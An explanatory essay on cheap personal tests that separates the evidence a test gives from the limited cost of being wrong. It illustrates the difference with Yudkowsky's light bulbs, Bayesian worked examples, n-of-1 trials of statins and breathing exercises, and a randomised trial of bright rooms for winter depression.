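# Cheap tests: evidence that corrects a belief versus a low cost of being wrong

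## Two things a cheap test provides

A cheap test is a quick, low-cost trial of a belief that gives a result the person can see. People run such tests on diets, sleeping habits, study methods and job applications, often because they doubt expert advice and cannot settle the doubt by argument. A cheap test produces evidence, which can correct a mistaken belief. It also limits the cost of error, meaning what a person loses by acting on a false belief. People tend to treat these as a single advantage because they so often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Evidence affects epistemic warrant, the support a belief has regardless of the cost of being wrong. Whether acting is sensible depends instead on the cost of error, and most of all on whether the person has a bounded downside, meaning a loss with a known upper limit that they can bear.

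### The light bulbs

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives an example that readers have argued about ever since. Yudkowsky writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence and has no medical training. His wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment is to sit for half an hour a day in front of a light box, a lamp that delivers about 10,000 lux (a measure of how much light falls on a surface). By 2014 she had tried a small light box for an hour a day, and it had not worked, but a stay in sunny Chile during the northern winter had helped. Yudkowsky concluded that the obvious next thing to try was much more light at home.

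Yudkowsky searched the web for anyone who had done this, tried harder when his first search terms failed, and still found nothing, so he went ahead. The first bulbs, the cheapest he could find from Hong Kong, were dim and poor in colour, and he replaced them with more expensive American ones. He ended up hanging 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in the bedroom, each about as bright as an old 60-watt bulb. A timer turned on the bedroom lights at 7:30, before Brienne woke, and the strings stayed lit until nine at night, according to Arbital's *How to build your own Lumenator*, a set of instructions on an online encyclopaedia. Yudkowsky put the level in the flat at roughly 2,000 lux, which is far dimmer than a light box but lasts all day. Someone at home from 7:30 to nine would receive about 27,000 lux-hours, against 5,000 from the standard half-hour light-box session. Multiplying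 brightness by time is a crude measure, though researchers did arrive at the half-hour session by using brighter light for less time.

He put the cost of testing his suspicion at about $600, less than the alternative of sending Brienne to Chile for four months. After the first hundred or so bulbs were up, it occurred to him that the best academic work is sometimes not online, so he spent $6 on a used volume of papers about the disorder. He found no results in it for light above 10,000 lux and no experiment with bright artificial light through the whole day. He gave this little weight because he thought there was a nearly even chance that some researcher had tried it. A reader later pointed him to an earlier account on the web by someone who had.

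The treatment seems to have helped. Brienne's symptoms were mostly gone in the winter of 2015. In the winter of 2016 she spent most of her time under fewer lights and the cure was only partial, but she still suffered much less than in the years before the bulbs and no longer had suicidal thoughts. Yudkowsky added that he would be moderately surprised if the method worked reliably for other people. Researchers studied that question some years later in a randomised trial of very bright light.

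The $600 partly bought evidence on whether more light works for her. That evidence has obvious weaknesses. Both of them knew the lights were on and hoped for an improvement, and there was no comparison winter in which chance alone decided whether she got the bulbs. The success in Chile, which gave him the idea, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a long holiday in a warm country changes a good deal besides the light. But her symptoms partly returned when she spent her time under fewer bulbs, as one would expect if the light had caused the improvement.

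The test also limited the damage. If the idea had been worthless, the couple would have lost a few hundred dollars and some evenings on a stepladder. That limit didn't depend on how good the idea was. But a failed test would also have meant more weeks of depression for a woman who had been suicidal in earlier winters, so the loss was tolerable only as long as they watched how she was doing and could still get her on a plane to Chile.

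Yudkowsky states the general principle later in the book, in a chapter on status and what he calls anxious underconfidence, a fear of failure far out of proportion to its consequences. He describes someone who wanted programming work at a start-up and believed they needed three months of practice before a serious interview. Yudkowsky advised trying one interview to find out. He writes that the mark of anxious people is that they leave predictions of their own failure untested "even when they would be cheap to test", and even when failing leads to nothing "that a non-phobic third party would rate as terrible".

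That sentence sets two conditions. The first is that a prediction could prove wrong and it is easy to find out whether it does. The second is that little is lost if the pessimist was right. The interview meets both, since the applicant learns something about how employers see them and risks an afternoon and some embarrassment. Without the second condition, the advice would cover experiments that kill people, and without the first it would permit anything harmless, whether or not anyone learned from it. Neither condition concerns how much the result reveals. One rejection from one interviewer on a bad day is weak evidence that a person cannot program, however easy it was to get.

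### Evidence and expected value in numbers

Probability theory has a measure for how much a result reveals. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

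Odds here are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose, using invented figures, that before buying any bulbs Yudkowsky gave a 30 per cent chance to the claim that much more light relieves Brienne's depression. Suppose also that a clearly better winter had an 80 per cent chance if the claim was true and a 20 per cent chance if it was false, because winters differ and hope alone can lift a mood. A better winter then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 30/70, about 0.43, by 4 gives 1.71, which is a posterior of 63 per cent. If the winter is no better, the ratio is 20/80, the odds fall to about 0.11, and the posterior is just under 10 per cent.

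On these assumptions, one good winter moves him from doubting the claim to thinking it somewhat more likely than not, which is well short of proof. To check the arithmetic, take the 38 per cent chance, before the test, of a better winter. Weighted by their chances, the two possible posteriors average exactly 30 per cent, the probability he started with. This holds for any test, so a person who expects a test to strengthen their belief on average has made a mistake.

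Whether to hang the bulbs is a separate calculation. The expected value of a choice is the sum of what each outcome is worth, multiplied by its probability. Say that relief from the depression at home is worth $5,000 to the couple, that they get it only if the claim is true, and that the bulbs cost $600 either way. The expected value of trying is 0.30 × $5,000 − $600, or $900. With a prior of only 15 per cent it is still $150, although the claim is then far more likely to be false than true. (The break-even probability, here 12 per cent, is known as the action threshold.)

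The first calculation doesn't use the $600, and the second doesn't use the likelihood ratio of 4. If the bulbs had cost $6,000, a better winter would have supported the claim just as strongly, but trying them would have been a bad bet at a prior of 30 per cent. If the couple had been very bad at noticing changes in her mood, the likelihood ratio would have fallen towards 1, but buying the bulbs would have been just as reasonable for that winter. People often run a test because it is cheap and clearly worth trying, then gradually come to feel that the belief behind it is well supported too.

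Yudkowsky's other experiments show why the size of the loss matters to someone who often runs such tests. He calls the light bulbs a cherry-picked anecdote, and *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, lists some experiments that failed. He spent several weeks on research and then months adjusting a home-made ketogenic meal drink (low in carbohydrate, so that the body burns fat), but it did not keep his weight down as he had hoped. Neither did the Shangri-La diet, in which people take flavourless, high-calorie food at set times of day. But an imported anti-fungal shampoo cleared up dandruff that a dermatologist's steroid cream had not. He also bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after experiments had already excluded 90 per cent of the range of masses it might have. When they found it in the remaining tenth, he paid, raised his opinion of theoretical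 physics considerably, and made no more bets of that kind.

That record is mixed, and a reader who heard only about the bulbs would overestimate how often such hunches succeed. But no single failure on the list lost him much besides time, so he could tolerate several for each success. The Higgs bet is a slightly odd case, because the evidence came from a particle accelerator and would have arrived whether or not he had bet $25. The bet added a definite moment at which he had to admit that he was wrong.

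### The four combinations

Since a result can be informative or not, and the possible loss limited or not, there are four cases. Each has a familiar example.

| | Loss limited | Loss not limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Informative** | Painting a sample square on a wall | Walking out on a frozen lake to see whether the ice holds |
| **Uninformative** | Taking a remedy for a cold | Dropping fire insurance for a year to see whether it is needed |

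A paint sample is a good example of a cheap test. A small pot costs a few dollars, you can see that same evening whether the colour looks wrong in evening light, and if it does, another coat covers it.

A cold remedy also costs little and does no harm, but colds go away by themselves. Someone who takes the tablets and feels better within the week would very probably have done so without them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Repeating this every winter adds hardly any evidence, though it can make the person much more convinced. There is nothing wrong with taking the tablets, but it is a mistake to cite the recoveries as proof that they work.

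The frozen lake has the reverse problem. Walking to the middle shows beyond doubt whether the ice will bear a person that day. If it won't, the walker may drown before using that information, and the quality of the evidence does nothing to reduce that loss. It is more sensible to find out another way, such as by drilling a hole near the bank and measuring the thickness.

Going without fire insurance is the worst of the four, and it is easy to mistake for a success because years of saved premiums feel like confirmation that the risk is low. Suppose the owner thinks the house has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning in any year, while the insurer thinks it is 1 in 300. A year without a fire has a probability of 99.97 per cent if the owner is right and 99.67 per cent if the insurer is, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.003. Twenty years in a row without a fire would raise the ratio only to about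 1.06, which should barely change the owner's opinion. Throughout those years, the owner risks losing the whole house.

Both the evidence a test provides and the cost of being wrong are matters of degree, so real cases fall between the extremes. The light bulbs belong with the paint sample, though this is clearer for the money than for the evidence.

### The dispute over deferring to experts

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes the book as a meditation on when a person may reasonably "act as if you know better" than the leading experts. Yudkowsky argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that one should generally defer to experts or to average informed opinion even when one's own reasoning disagrees. He argues that expert institutions differ enormously in how well they do particular jobs, and that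 one can often see why by looking at what they reward. He defers to the stock market on the short-term prices of large companies, because anyone who spots an error there can make a fortune by correcting it. He did not defer to the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and no outsider could step in and do the job better, so a bad policy could last. He thought medical research was more like the bank. Researchers compete for publications and grants, and few of them gain by hanging 130 bulbs in somebody's flat, so he could infer little from the lack of a published trial about whether the bulbs would work. *Living in an Inadequate World* recommends deciding case by case whether to trust oneself or the institution, "checking the results whenever you can". Yudkowsky expects to find a better answer than the available one,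 for his own use and after weeks of work, only about once a year.

Gregory Lewis, who was then researching global catastrophic biological risks, made the opposing case in the same year. He argues that in virtually all matters, a person's credence (their degree of belief) should follow the balance of opinion among their epistemic peers and superiors, with their own conviction counting for no more than that of one other peer. Suppose Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, equally able and equally informed, is 40 per cent sure. A bystander who knows only this should say 60. Adam should say 60 too, because his 80 already reflects his reasons, and using them again would count them twice. An amateur who disagrees with a real expert should simply adopt the expert's credence. Showing that the experts have biases or bad incentives does not change this unless the amateur can also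 show that he does better, and Lewis thinks that few can. He still wants people to investigate, but asks them to keep the credence they reach by their own reasoning separate from the one they hold after taking other people's views into account, so that a researcher can pursue a hunch while believing that it is probably wrong. He also makes an exception that covers much of what happened in Yudkowsky's flat. When somebody reports that a diet helped their back pain, Lewis is inclined to believe them, placebo or not, since people have privileged access to what worked for them. He becomes sceptical when they generalise to other patients, or against the doctors, from a single trial with no control and no blinding. He therefore rated the light bulbs as weak support for Yudkowsky's wider case.

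## Measuring the evidence in a trial on one person

Since the 1980s, physicians have been able to answer Lewis's objection to uncontrolled, unblinded trials by running n-of-1 trials. In these, one person (n = 1) switches between a treatment and a comparison several times, in random order and if possible without knowing which they are getting. Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues presented the method to ordinary doctors in *Determining Optimal Therapy* (1986), because such doctors often treat a single patient as a kind of experiment, which is very open to bias.

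The group worked at McMaster University in Canada, and the idea came from a man whose asthma stayed badly controlled although he took several drugs for it. One was theophylline, which relaxes the airways. His doctors gave him theophylline and a matching placebo (a dummy drug) in paired periods while he kept a symptom diary. After two pairs he ended the trial because the answer was clear to him, and the doctor who had set it up agreed after reading the diary. When they looked up which periods were which, they found that he had been much worse on theophylline. He stopped taking it, and his asthma stayed better on a lower dose of steroids, according to *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017), which Guyatt co-wrote.

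### What each step prevents

The patient and doctor first check that the problem suits the method. The condition has to be long-lasting and fairly stable. A cold is unsuitable because it gets better on its own, which would make whichever tablet the patient took last look more effective. Chronic pain and asthma are better candidates. The treatment has to start working quickly, and it has to wear off quickly so that the patient can return to the starting point before the next comparison. This excludes surgery and anything else a person can have only once.

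A trial on one person is divided into pairs of periods, with the treatment in one period of each pair and the comparison in the other. Several pairs are necessary because symptoms vary for many reasons, and a single switch can easily coincide with a good week. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, point out that people who seem to respond in a first comparison often do not respond in a second.

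A coin or a computer sets the order within each pair, partly because of regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary spell to follow an unusually bad one. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment*, describe how it misleads people who take statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs. Someone who suspects the tablets of causing muscle pain stops taking them when the pain is at its worst, and so likely to ease anyway. They start again when the pain has gone, so it can only get worse. Having seen relief on stopping and pain on restarting, they are now sure the tablets are the cause. The researchers write that such informal experiments "replace uncertainty with confident, incorrect conclusions".

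Random order also rules out reversed cause and effect. If someone takes a supplement mostly on days when they already feel energetic, their records will show a correlation between the supplement and energy. If a coin flip sets the schedule, how they feel has no influence on what they take.

The order of the periods matters too, because many conditions drift slowly over time. Suppose A is the comparison, B is the treatment, and the patient improves by one point per period whatever they take. The order AABB makes B look two points better than A, and ABAB makes it look one point better. With ABBA the drift cancels out. Nobody knows in advance what shape a drift will have, so tossing a coin to decide the order within each pair of periods is a sensible default.

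If a drug is still acting during the placebo period, the placebo scores look better than they should, and the drug's real effect seems smaller or disappears from the results. This is called carry-over. The usual remedy is a washout, a gap between periods long enough for the last treatment to fade. Konigorski and colleagues warn that leaving a patient untreated can do harm. An alternative is to switch directly and ignore the scores from the first days of each new period.

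Blinding separates the effect of a treatment from the effect of expecting it to work. In 1800 the English physician John Haygarth published a comparison of metal "tractors", rods sold to relieve rheumatism, with wooden copies, and showed that the benefit came from the patients' imagination. In a modern trial a pharmacist prepares identical capsules, and neither patient nor doctor knows which is which until the end. Blinding is impossible for exercise and many other treatments. A randomised comparison is still fair without blinding, as Konigorski and colleagues explain, but it measures the effect of the treatment together with the effect of knowing that one is getting it. That may be enough for someone who only wants to feel better, but it is a poor guide to whether the drug itself does anything.

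The patient also decides before starting which outcome will count. If the treatment is useless and the patient rates five unrelated symptoms through three pairs, each symptom has a one-in-eight chance of favouring the treatment all three times, so there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will. A patient who chooses the outcome afterwards will therefore often find a symptom that seems to have improved.

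If someone allows for up to five pairs but stops as soon as the treatment is ahead, a useless treatment will finish ahead 69 per cent of the time. Agreeing on the number of pairs beforehand prevents this. Reporting all the wins and losses also helps, because readers can then see when a lead rests on a single win. The patient should still be able to end any period early if the symptoms become intolerable.

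### Counting the pairs

The simplest way to measure the evidence from such a trial is to count how many pairs favoured the treatment. If the treatment does nothing, each pair has a 50 per cent chance of favouring it. Suppose the chance is 90 per cent if it works, since a bad week can still spoil a comparison. The probability that three pairs out of three favour the treatment is then 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, if it does nothing and 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, if it works. Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.8. For five pairs out of five, the ratio is about 19.

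A patient might give the treatment only a 20 per cent chance of working, perhaps because the doctors are sceptical. The prior odds are then 20/80, or 0.25. Three wins out of three raise the odds to 1.46, a posterior probability of 59 per cent, and five out of five raise them to 4.7, or 83 per cent.

Another patient with the same prior takes the tablets, knowing what they are, and reports "I felt better". Suppose that 60 per cent of people would say this even if the tablets did nothing, because most people start a remedy when their symptoms are bad and hope that it will work, and that 90 per cent would say it if the tablets worked. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, and the posterior is 27 per cent. The report is weak evidence that the tablets work, however much better the patient feels.

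| Result | Chance without an effect | Chance with an effect | Likelihood ratio | Posterior (prior 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt better", once, unblinded | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 pairs out of 3 | 37.5% | 24.3% | 0.65 | 14% |
| 3 pairs out of 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% | 5.8 | 59% |
| 4 pairs out of 5 | 15.6% | 32.8% | 2.1 | 34% |
| 5 pairs out of 5 | 3.1% | 59.0% | 18.9 | 83% |

In the row for two pairs out of three, the probability that the treatment works has fallen even though it won the majority, because on these assumptions a working treatment seldom loses. Each win multiplies the odds that it works by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each loss multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so it takes nearly three wins to make up for one loss.

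These results assume that an effective treatment wins 90 per cent of pairs. If its effect is small compared with the patient's ordinary ups and downs, it might win only 70 per cent, and five wins out of five would then give a ratio of 5.4 and a posterior of 57 per cent. Detecting a modest benefit therefore takes a longer trial than detecting a large one.

Repetition does not make up for a lack of blinding. Suppose that hope alone would make a patient rate the treated period as the better one 75 per cent of the time. Each win then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, so five wins in a row give a ratio of 2.5, compared with 19 in the blinded trial.

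By this count the asthma patient's two pairs were modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 for the claim that theophylline made him worse. He and his doctor were more certain than that because the difference was large, and counting wins ignores size. A fuller analysis uses the daily scores, but a month of them holds much less information than the number of days suggests, because each day's symptoms resemble those of the day before (autocorrelation). If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5, an average over 28 days is only about as reliable as one over ten unrelated days. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N-of-1 trials in clinical research*, report that more than 2,000 patients have taken part in published n-of-1 trials, and cite a review in which 83.8 per cent of the studies ignored autocorrelation.

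### Two trials of statin side effects

Statins suit this method because many people are sure that the tablets make them ache, while large placebo-controlled trials find no difference in aching between statin and placebo. Howard and colleagues ran a British trial called SAMSON with 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects that began within two weeks of starting. Each got twelve one-month bottles in random order, four with the statin atorvastatin, four with a placebo and four empty. The participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone every day, and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

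The average symptom score was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The side effects were real, since patients felt about twice as bad when taking tablets, but nearly all of the increase also appeared on placebo. Doctors call this the nocebo effect, harm that comes from expecting harm. The researchers divided the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin and got a "nocebo ratio" of 0.90. Without the months with empty bottles, nobody could have told whether the symptoms on placebo came from taking a tablet or were aches the patients had anyway.

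Patients and doctors often treat the timing of symptoms as proof that a drug is to blame, and the trial lets us measure how strong that evidence is. Participants stopped early in 21.6 per cent of the statin months and 17.2 per cent of the placebo months. An intolerable month was only about 1.3 times as likely on the statin, so it was weaker evidence than "I felt better" in the invented example. Quick relief after stopping was no more useful as evidence against the statin. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days in 50 per cent of cases when people stopped the statin and 60 per cent when they stopped the placebo.

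SAMSON also had a problem with its outcome measure. The researchers had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each participant, but some people had fewer symptoms on statins than off them, so the calculation meant dividing by numbers that were close to zero or negative. The planned method gave a ratio of 2.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −62 to 67, which is too wide to be useful. On the advice of an independent statistician, they pooled everyone's scores before dividing, and they published both results. Because they changed the measure after some participants had finished, it deserves a little less trust than a planned one, but the change does not affect the three average scores.

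*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, StatinWISE, of 200 people who had stopped statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Each had six two-month periods, three on atorvastatin and three on placebo. To avoid carry-over, participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 10 only in the last week of each period. Among the 151 people who gave scores for both statin and placebo periods, symptoms were on average 0.11 points lower on the statin, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14, so there was no sign that the drug made them worse. A weakness is that 86 of the 200 did not finish. However, 18 people withdrew because of intolerable muscle symptoms while on the statin and 13 while on the placebo, a difference too small to suggest that everyone who could not tolerate the drug had left.

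At the end the participants received their own results, and 113 of them discussed these with a doctor. Seventeen had scored at least one point higher on the statin, and learned that it might be contributing to their symptoms. Nine of those 17 (53 per cent) planned to restart it anyway, as did 65 of the 96 (68 per cent) who learned that it was probably not to blame. The small gap is less surprising given that, with only three periods on each side, a one-point difference can easily be chance, especially for a drug that had no effect on the group as a whole. In SAMSON, 30 of the 60 were back on statins six months after the trial, and most of the others gave side effects as their reason for not taking them.

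Both trials tested a single drug at one dose, and SAMSON included only people whose symptoms had started quickly. Within those limits, the trials provided evidence that an informal test cannot. Many participants had already run the informal test, some several times with different statins, and reached the wrong conclusion.

### Whether patients end up better off

A correct answer is useful to a patient only if it leads to better treatment. *The n-of-1 Randomized Controlled Trial* (1990) reports the results of a service that the McMaster group set up to run n-of-1 trials for local doctors. The service planned 73 trials, began 70 and completed 57, of which 50 gave a definite answer. In 15 trials, 39 per cent of those with the relevant data, the doctor changed the treatment plan, and in 11 of these the doctor stopped a drug that the patient would otherwise have taken indefinitely. These results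 are encouraging, but an answer could count as definite because the trial left the doctor highly confident, even if the doctor was wrong. The service also had no comparison group of patients who got ordinary care.

*Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial known as PREEMPT, on 215 people in northern California with chronic muscle or joint pain. The researchers randomly assigned 108 of them to run an n-of-1 trial with the help of a phone app and 107 to usual care. Each person in the first group chose two pain treatments with their clinician, tried each two to four times for a week or two at a time, and answered daily questions about pain and side effects. Six months after the start, the researchers measured how much pain interfered with daily life in both groups.

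The score on the primary outcome fell in both groups. It was 1.36 points lower (better) in the n-of-1 group, on a scale from 41 to 78, but the confidence interval ran from −2.91 to 0.19, so the difference could have been due to chance. Among the secondary outcomes, the n-of-1 group did better only on how much patients felt they shared in decisions about their medicines. "The primary outcome failed, contrary to our expectations," Kravitz told the medical news site Healio (2018). Still, 86 patients (88 per cent) agreed that the app could help people like them manage their pain.

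PREEMPT may have found no clear benefit because the two treatments each patient chose were about equally good, in which case even a perfect trial could not have helped much. The evidence may also have been weak because the patients knew what they were taking; the registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *N-of-1 trials using mHealth in chronic pain*, describes the study as open label. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* reports that, among the 87 people who finished their trials and filled in the questionnaires, preferences shifted, but not always in the expected direction. The confidence interval is also consistent with a small real benefit. PREEMPT is therefore good evidence against a large average gain for patients like these, but it provides little evidence about how accurate any one patient's result was.

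Mirza and colleagues admit that earlier comparisons of n-of-1 trials with conventional care had been similarly disappointing. McMaster closed its n-of-1 service when local doctors lost interest, and a service at the University of Washington ended when the money ran out.

### Gwern Branwen's experiments on himself

People also do this outside clinics. In *Self-experiment risk-taking interview*, Elizabeth van Nostrand and Gwern Branwen (2026) discuss a long series of experiments that Branwen, an independent writer, ran on himself, mostly with supplements and other things that might improve his sleep or work. He refused some kinds of risk altogether, including anything that needed an injection. Where he could, he randomised the days and blinded himself to what he was taking. Although he knew all about the placebo effect, he would be convinced that something was working and then find, on checking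 the code, that he had taken the placebo that day.

His most instructive case is low-level laser therapy, a treatment with weak red or infrared light. A year of his own records showed a strong correlation between using the laser and being productive, and he was sure that it worked. He could not blind himself to a light, so he tossed a coin to decide whether to use it, and the effect went to exactly zero. Expectation cannot explain the change, because he knew when he was using the laser in both cases. Before the coin tosses, however, he had chosen the days himself. He thinks that being productive had led him to use the laser, rather than the laser making him productive.

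Other experiments gave clearer answers. He suspected that vitamin D in the evening would disturb his sleep, so he took a dose every day and randomised only whether he took it in the morning or at night. Because the total stayed constant, he didn't need to wait for the vitamin to build up or wear off. The evening dose made his sleep measurably worse. He also ran a blinded test of LSD microdosing (taking doses too small to cause a trip) and found no benefit, at a time when enthusiasts made large claims for it.

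The vitamin D design works only when the timing of a dose matters. Slow-acting treatments have no such shortcut, so Branwen thinks they are almost impossible to test on oneself. If a treatment acts and wears off within a day, a month or two of data is usually enough. If it takes about three days to start working and also needs a washout, he estimates that the same test takes around six months, "and nobody does 6 months". He also cites a rule of thumb from the statistician Andrew Gelman that detecting how two treatments affect each other takes about 16 times as much data as detecting the effect of one.

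A trial of Yudkowsky's light bulbs has the same problem. If each period is a whole winter, one pair takes two years and five pairs take ten. Shorter periods within one winter might be possible, depending on how fast the benefit builds up and fades. But they would mean switching Brienne's lights off for weeks at a time, which could be dangerous.

Branwen has mostly given up these experiments because he stopped trusting his measurements, a problem that randomising can't fix. On his best days he would become absorbed in one project, skip the gym and go to bed late, and those days scored badly. If a score doesn't track what the person cares about, a treatment that helps will win only about half of the pairs, the same as a useless one, and the likelihood ratio will stay near 1 however long the trial runs.

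### A cheap trial with an unclear result

Phones have made n-of-1 trials much easier to run. In *Evaluation of two easy-to-implement digital breathing interventions*, Vetter, Kurth and Konigorski (2026) ran one on each of 76 junior doctors in Germany. Each doctor chose one of two short breathing exercises meant to reduce stress. One takes eight minutes, and neither needs equipment. For four weeks, an app told the doctors when to do the exercise, in alternate weeks, and asked them to rate their stress from 1 to 10 every day. They recorded 1,123 daily scores, a little over half of the possible 2,128.

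On average the exercises made very little difference, lowering stress by 0.18 points in one group and 0.07 in the other. The researchers emphasize how much individuals varied, with some apparently improving by as much as three points, and suggest that the exercises may help 10 of the 76 people, or even 31. But the estimates were better in the exercise weeks for 31 people and worse for 25, which is close to the even split expected if the exercises did nothing. Only two people's results had a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero, one in each direction, and chance alone would produce about that many. Ten people met the researchers' definition of a responder, which was at least a 70 per cent probability that the exercise lowered their stress by half a point or more. Even a responder therefore had up to a 30 per cent chance of having improved by less than that, or not at all.

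The design was sound for such a short trial. It had random assignment to one of two alternating orders, a daily outcome that the researchers had chosen in advance, and whole weeks as periods, so that restful weekends counted equally in both conditions. But two pairs of periods are too few when the effect is small and the scores vary a lot from day to day. The participants also could not be blind to whether they were doing breathing exercises.

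The time and money a test takes are thus separate from how informative it is. A breathing exercise takes a few minutes a day, and trying it for a month is reasonable even if the month cannot show whether it works. SAMSON needed a year of each participant's time and a specially manufactured placebo. Mirza and colleagues say n-of-1 trials failed to catch on because matched placebos are laborious to prepare and the trials take up doctors' time. Blinding and repetition usually add time or expense, so people who want a quick test tend to leave them out. Randomising is sometimes free. Branwen did it with a coin, and the result overturned a conclusion he had drawn from a year of careful records.

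## Which belief a personal result corrects

Branwen's coin tosses produced evidence only about himself. People who get a good result often draw broader conclusions. After the winter with the light bulbs, someone could draw three. The narrowest is that much more light relieves Brienne's depression. A broader one is that rooms lit very brightly all day treat winter depression in general better than a light box does. The broadest is that Yudkowsky is a better judge of such questions than the experts. Yudkowsky himself was cautious about other patients, but the story opens a book about when to trust one's own judgement, so readers have argued mostly about the broadest conclusion.

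### How much one good winter supports each belief

On the invented figures used earlier, Brienne is four times as likely to have a clearly better winter if more light works for her (80 per cent) as if it doesn't (20 per cent).

For the claim about patients in general, suppose bright rooms relieve half of all patients if they are the better treatment, and a quarter if they are not. Brienne could be one of the patients they relieve in either case. If bright rooms are the better treatment, her chance of a better winter is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. If they are not, it is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 35 per cent. The same winter therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 for the general claim.

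The claim about Yudkowsky's judgement works in the same way. Suppose that 40 per cent of his medical hunches are right if he judges such questions better than the experts, and 20 per cent if he doesn't. The chance of a better winter is then 44 per cent in the first case and 32 per cent in the second.

| Belief | Chance of a better winter if true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Prior → posterior |
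|---|---|---|---|---|
| More light relieves Brienne's depression | 80% | 20% | 4 | 30% → 63% |
| Bright rooms are the better treatment in general | 50% | 35% | 1.4 | 20% → 26% |
| Yudkowsky judges such questions better than the experts | 44% | 32% | 1.4 | 50% → 58% |

A more careful trial on Brienne would not help much with the two broader beliefs. Even if she knew for certain that more light worked for her, the likelihood ratio for each belief would be only 2, because she is one patient and the bulbs are one hunch. Someone would have to try the treatment on other patients to learn much more about it, and look at Yudkowsky's other hunches to learn about his judgement.

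### A randomised trial of very bright rooms

Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues tested the treatment on other patients in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (2021, published in a journal in 2022). They took the idea from Yudkowsky's book, and he helped them find funding and contributed to the early design. The 62 participants were adults whose major depression returned every winter and who were at home at least six hours a day, five days a week. In the winter of 2020–21, the researchers randomly assigned 32 of them to use a standard light box for half an hour each morning at a distance of 20 cm. The other 30 hung 40 to 70 very bright LED bulbs, which cost around €350 including cords, in a room where they spent at least six hours a day. Treatment lasted four weeks.

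Participants rated their symptoms on a 29-item questionnaire, and both groups averaged about 27 points at the start. After four weeks the average score had fallen by 11.6 points in the bright rooms (95 per cent confidence interval 8.5 to 14.7) and by 13.2 points with the light boxes (9.8 to 16.7). About a fifth of each group were in remission, which the researchers defined as a score below 9. Nobody who started treatment dropped out. Eight people in the bright rooms reported side effects, mostly headaches, compared with four who used light boxes.

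The light box came out 1.7 points ahead, a small gap compared with the standard deviation of individual improvements, which was about 9. The researchers ran no significance test because they considered the trial too small to show which treatment was better. Their published figures imply a 95 per cent interval for the difference from about 6 points in favour of the box to about 3 in favour of the rooms. MedPath's *Home-based light room therapy for seasonal affective disorder*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives a recruitment target of 176. Reaching it would have narrowed the interval by about 40 per cent.

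Even so, the result should change the general belief. It is about 16 times more probable if the two treatments are equally good than if these bright rooms are really four points better, but only about 3 times more probable than if they are really two points better. The trial is thus good evidence that bright rooms of this kind are not much better than a light box for the average patient, but weak evidence about whether they are slightly better.

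"Of this kind" matters because the rooms were dimmer than the paper's title suggests. The bulbs gave off 72,000 to 102,000 lumens (a measure of total light output), against at most about 1,500 from a light box, but their light spread through the whole room. Participants' phone-app measurements at eye level averaged roughly 1,400 lux with cold white bulbs and 1,800 with warm white ones, and individual rooms ranged from 500 to 6,800 lux. Over a typical treatment day's 6.75 hours under the lights, that comes to about 11,000 lux-hours, which is nearly twice the light-box group's dose but less than half of what someone at home all day would have received in Yudkowsky's flat.

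Within the bright-room group, people who measured more than 1,400 lux improved by 16.7 points on average, and those below it by 8.9. Each doubling of brightness was associated with about four more points of improvement. Sandkühler and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that more light works better, and they suggest testing brighter rooms. But nobody randomised the brightness. It depended on room size and how people hung the bulbs, and those who got more light may have differed in other ways, much as Branwen's laser days differed from his other days. It is also unfair to compare the half of one group that improved more with the whole of the other group.

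The trial also had no untreated or placebo group, so the researchers could not be sure that light caused the improvement in either group. They relied on earlier evidence that light boxes work. Visser, Rus-Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *BioClock*, describe one such study of 96 patients, in which 61 per cent went into remission after three weeks of bright light and 32 per cent after three weeks of dim light. That is a substantial effect, but remission was only about 1.9 times as likely with bright light as with dim light. Expectation may have favoured the light boxes in the bright-room trial, because their packaging advertised them for winter depression and the ordinary bulbs' packaging did not.

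### Patients whom a light box has failed

Brienne had already tried a light box without success, and Yudkowsky predicted only that the bulbs would work often enough to be worth trying for other people with severe, treatment-resistant depression. The trial did not test that prediction, because the researchers did not look for people whom light boxes had failed. They excluded anyone who had used light therapy in the previous four months.

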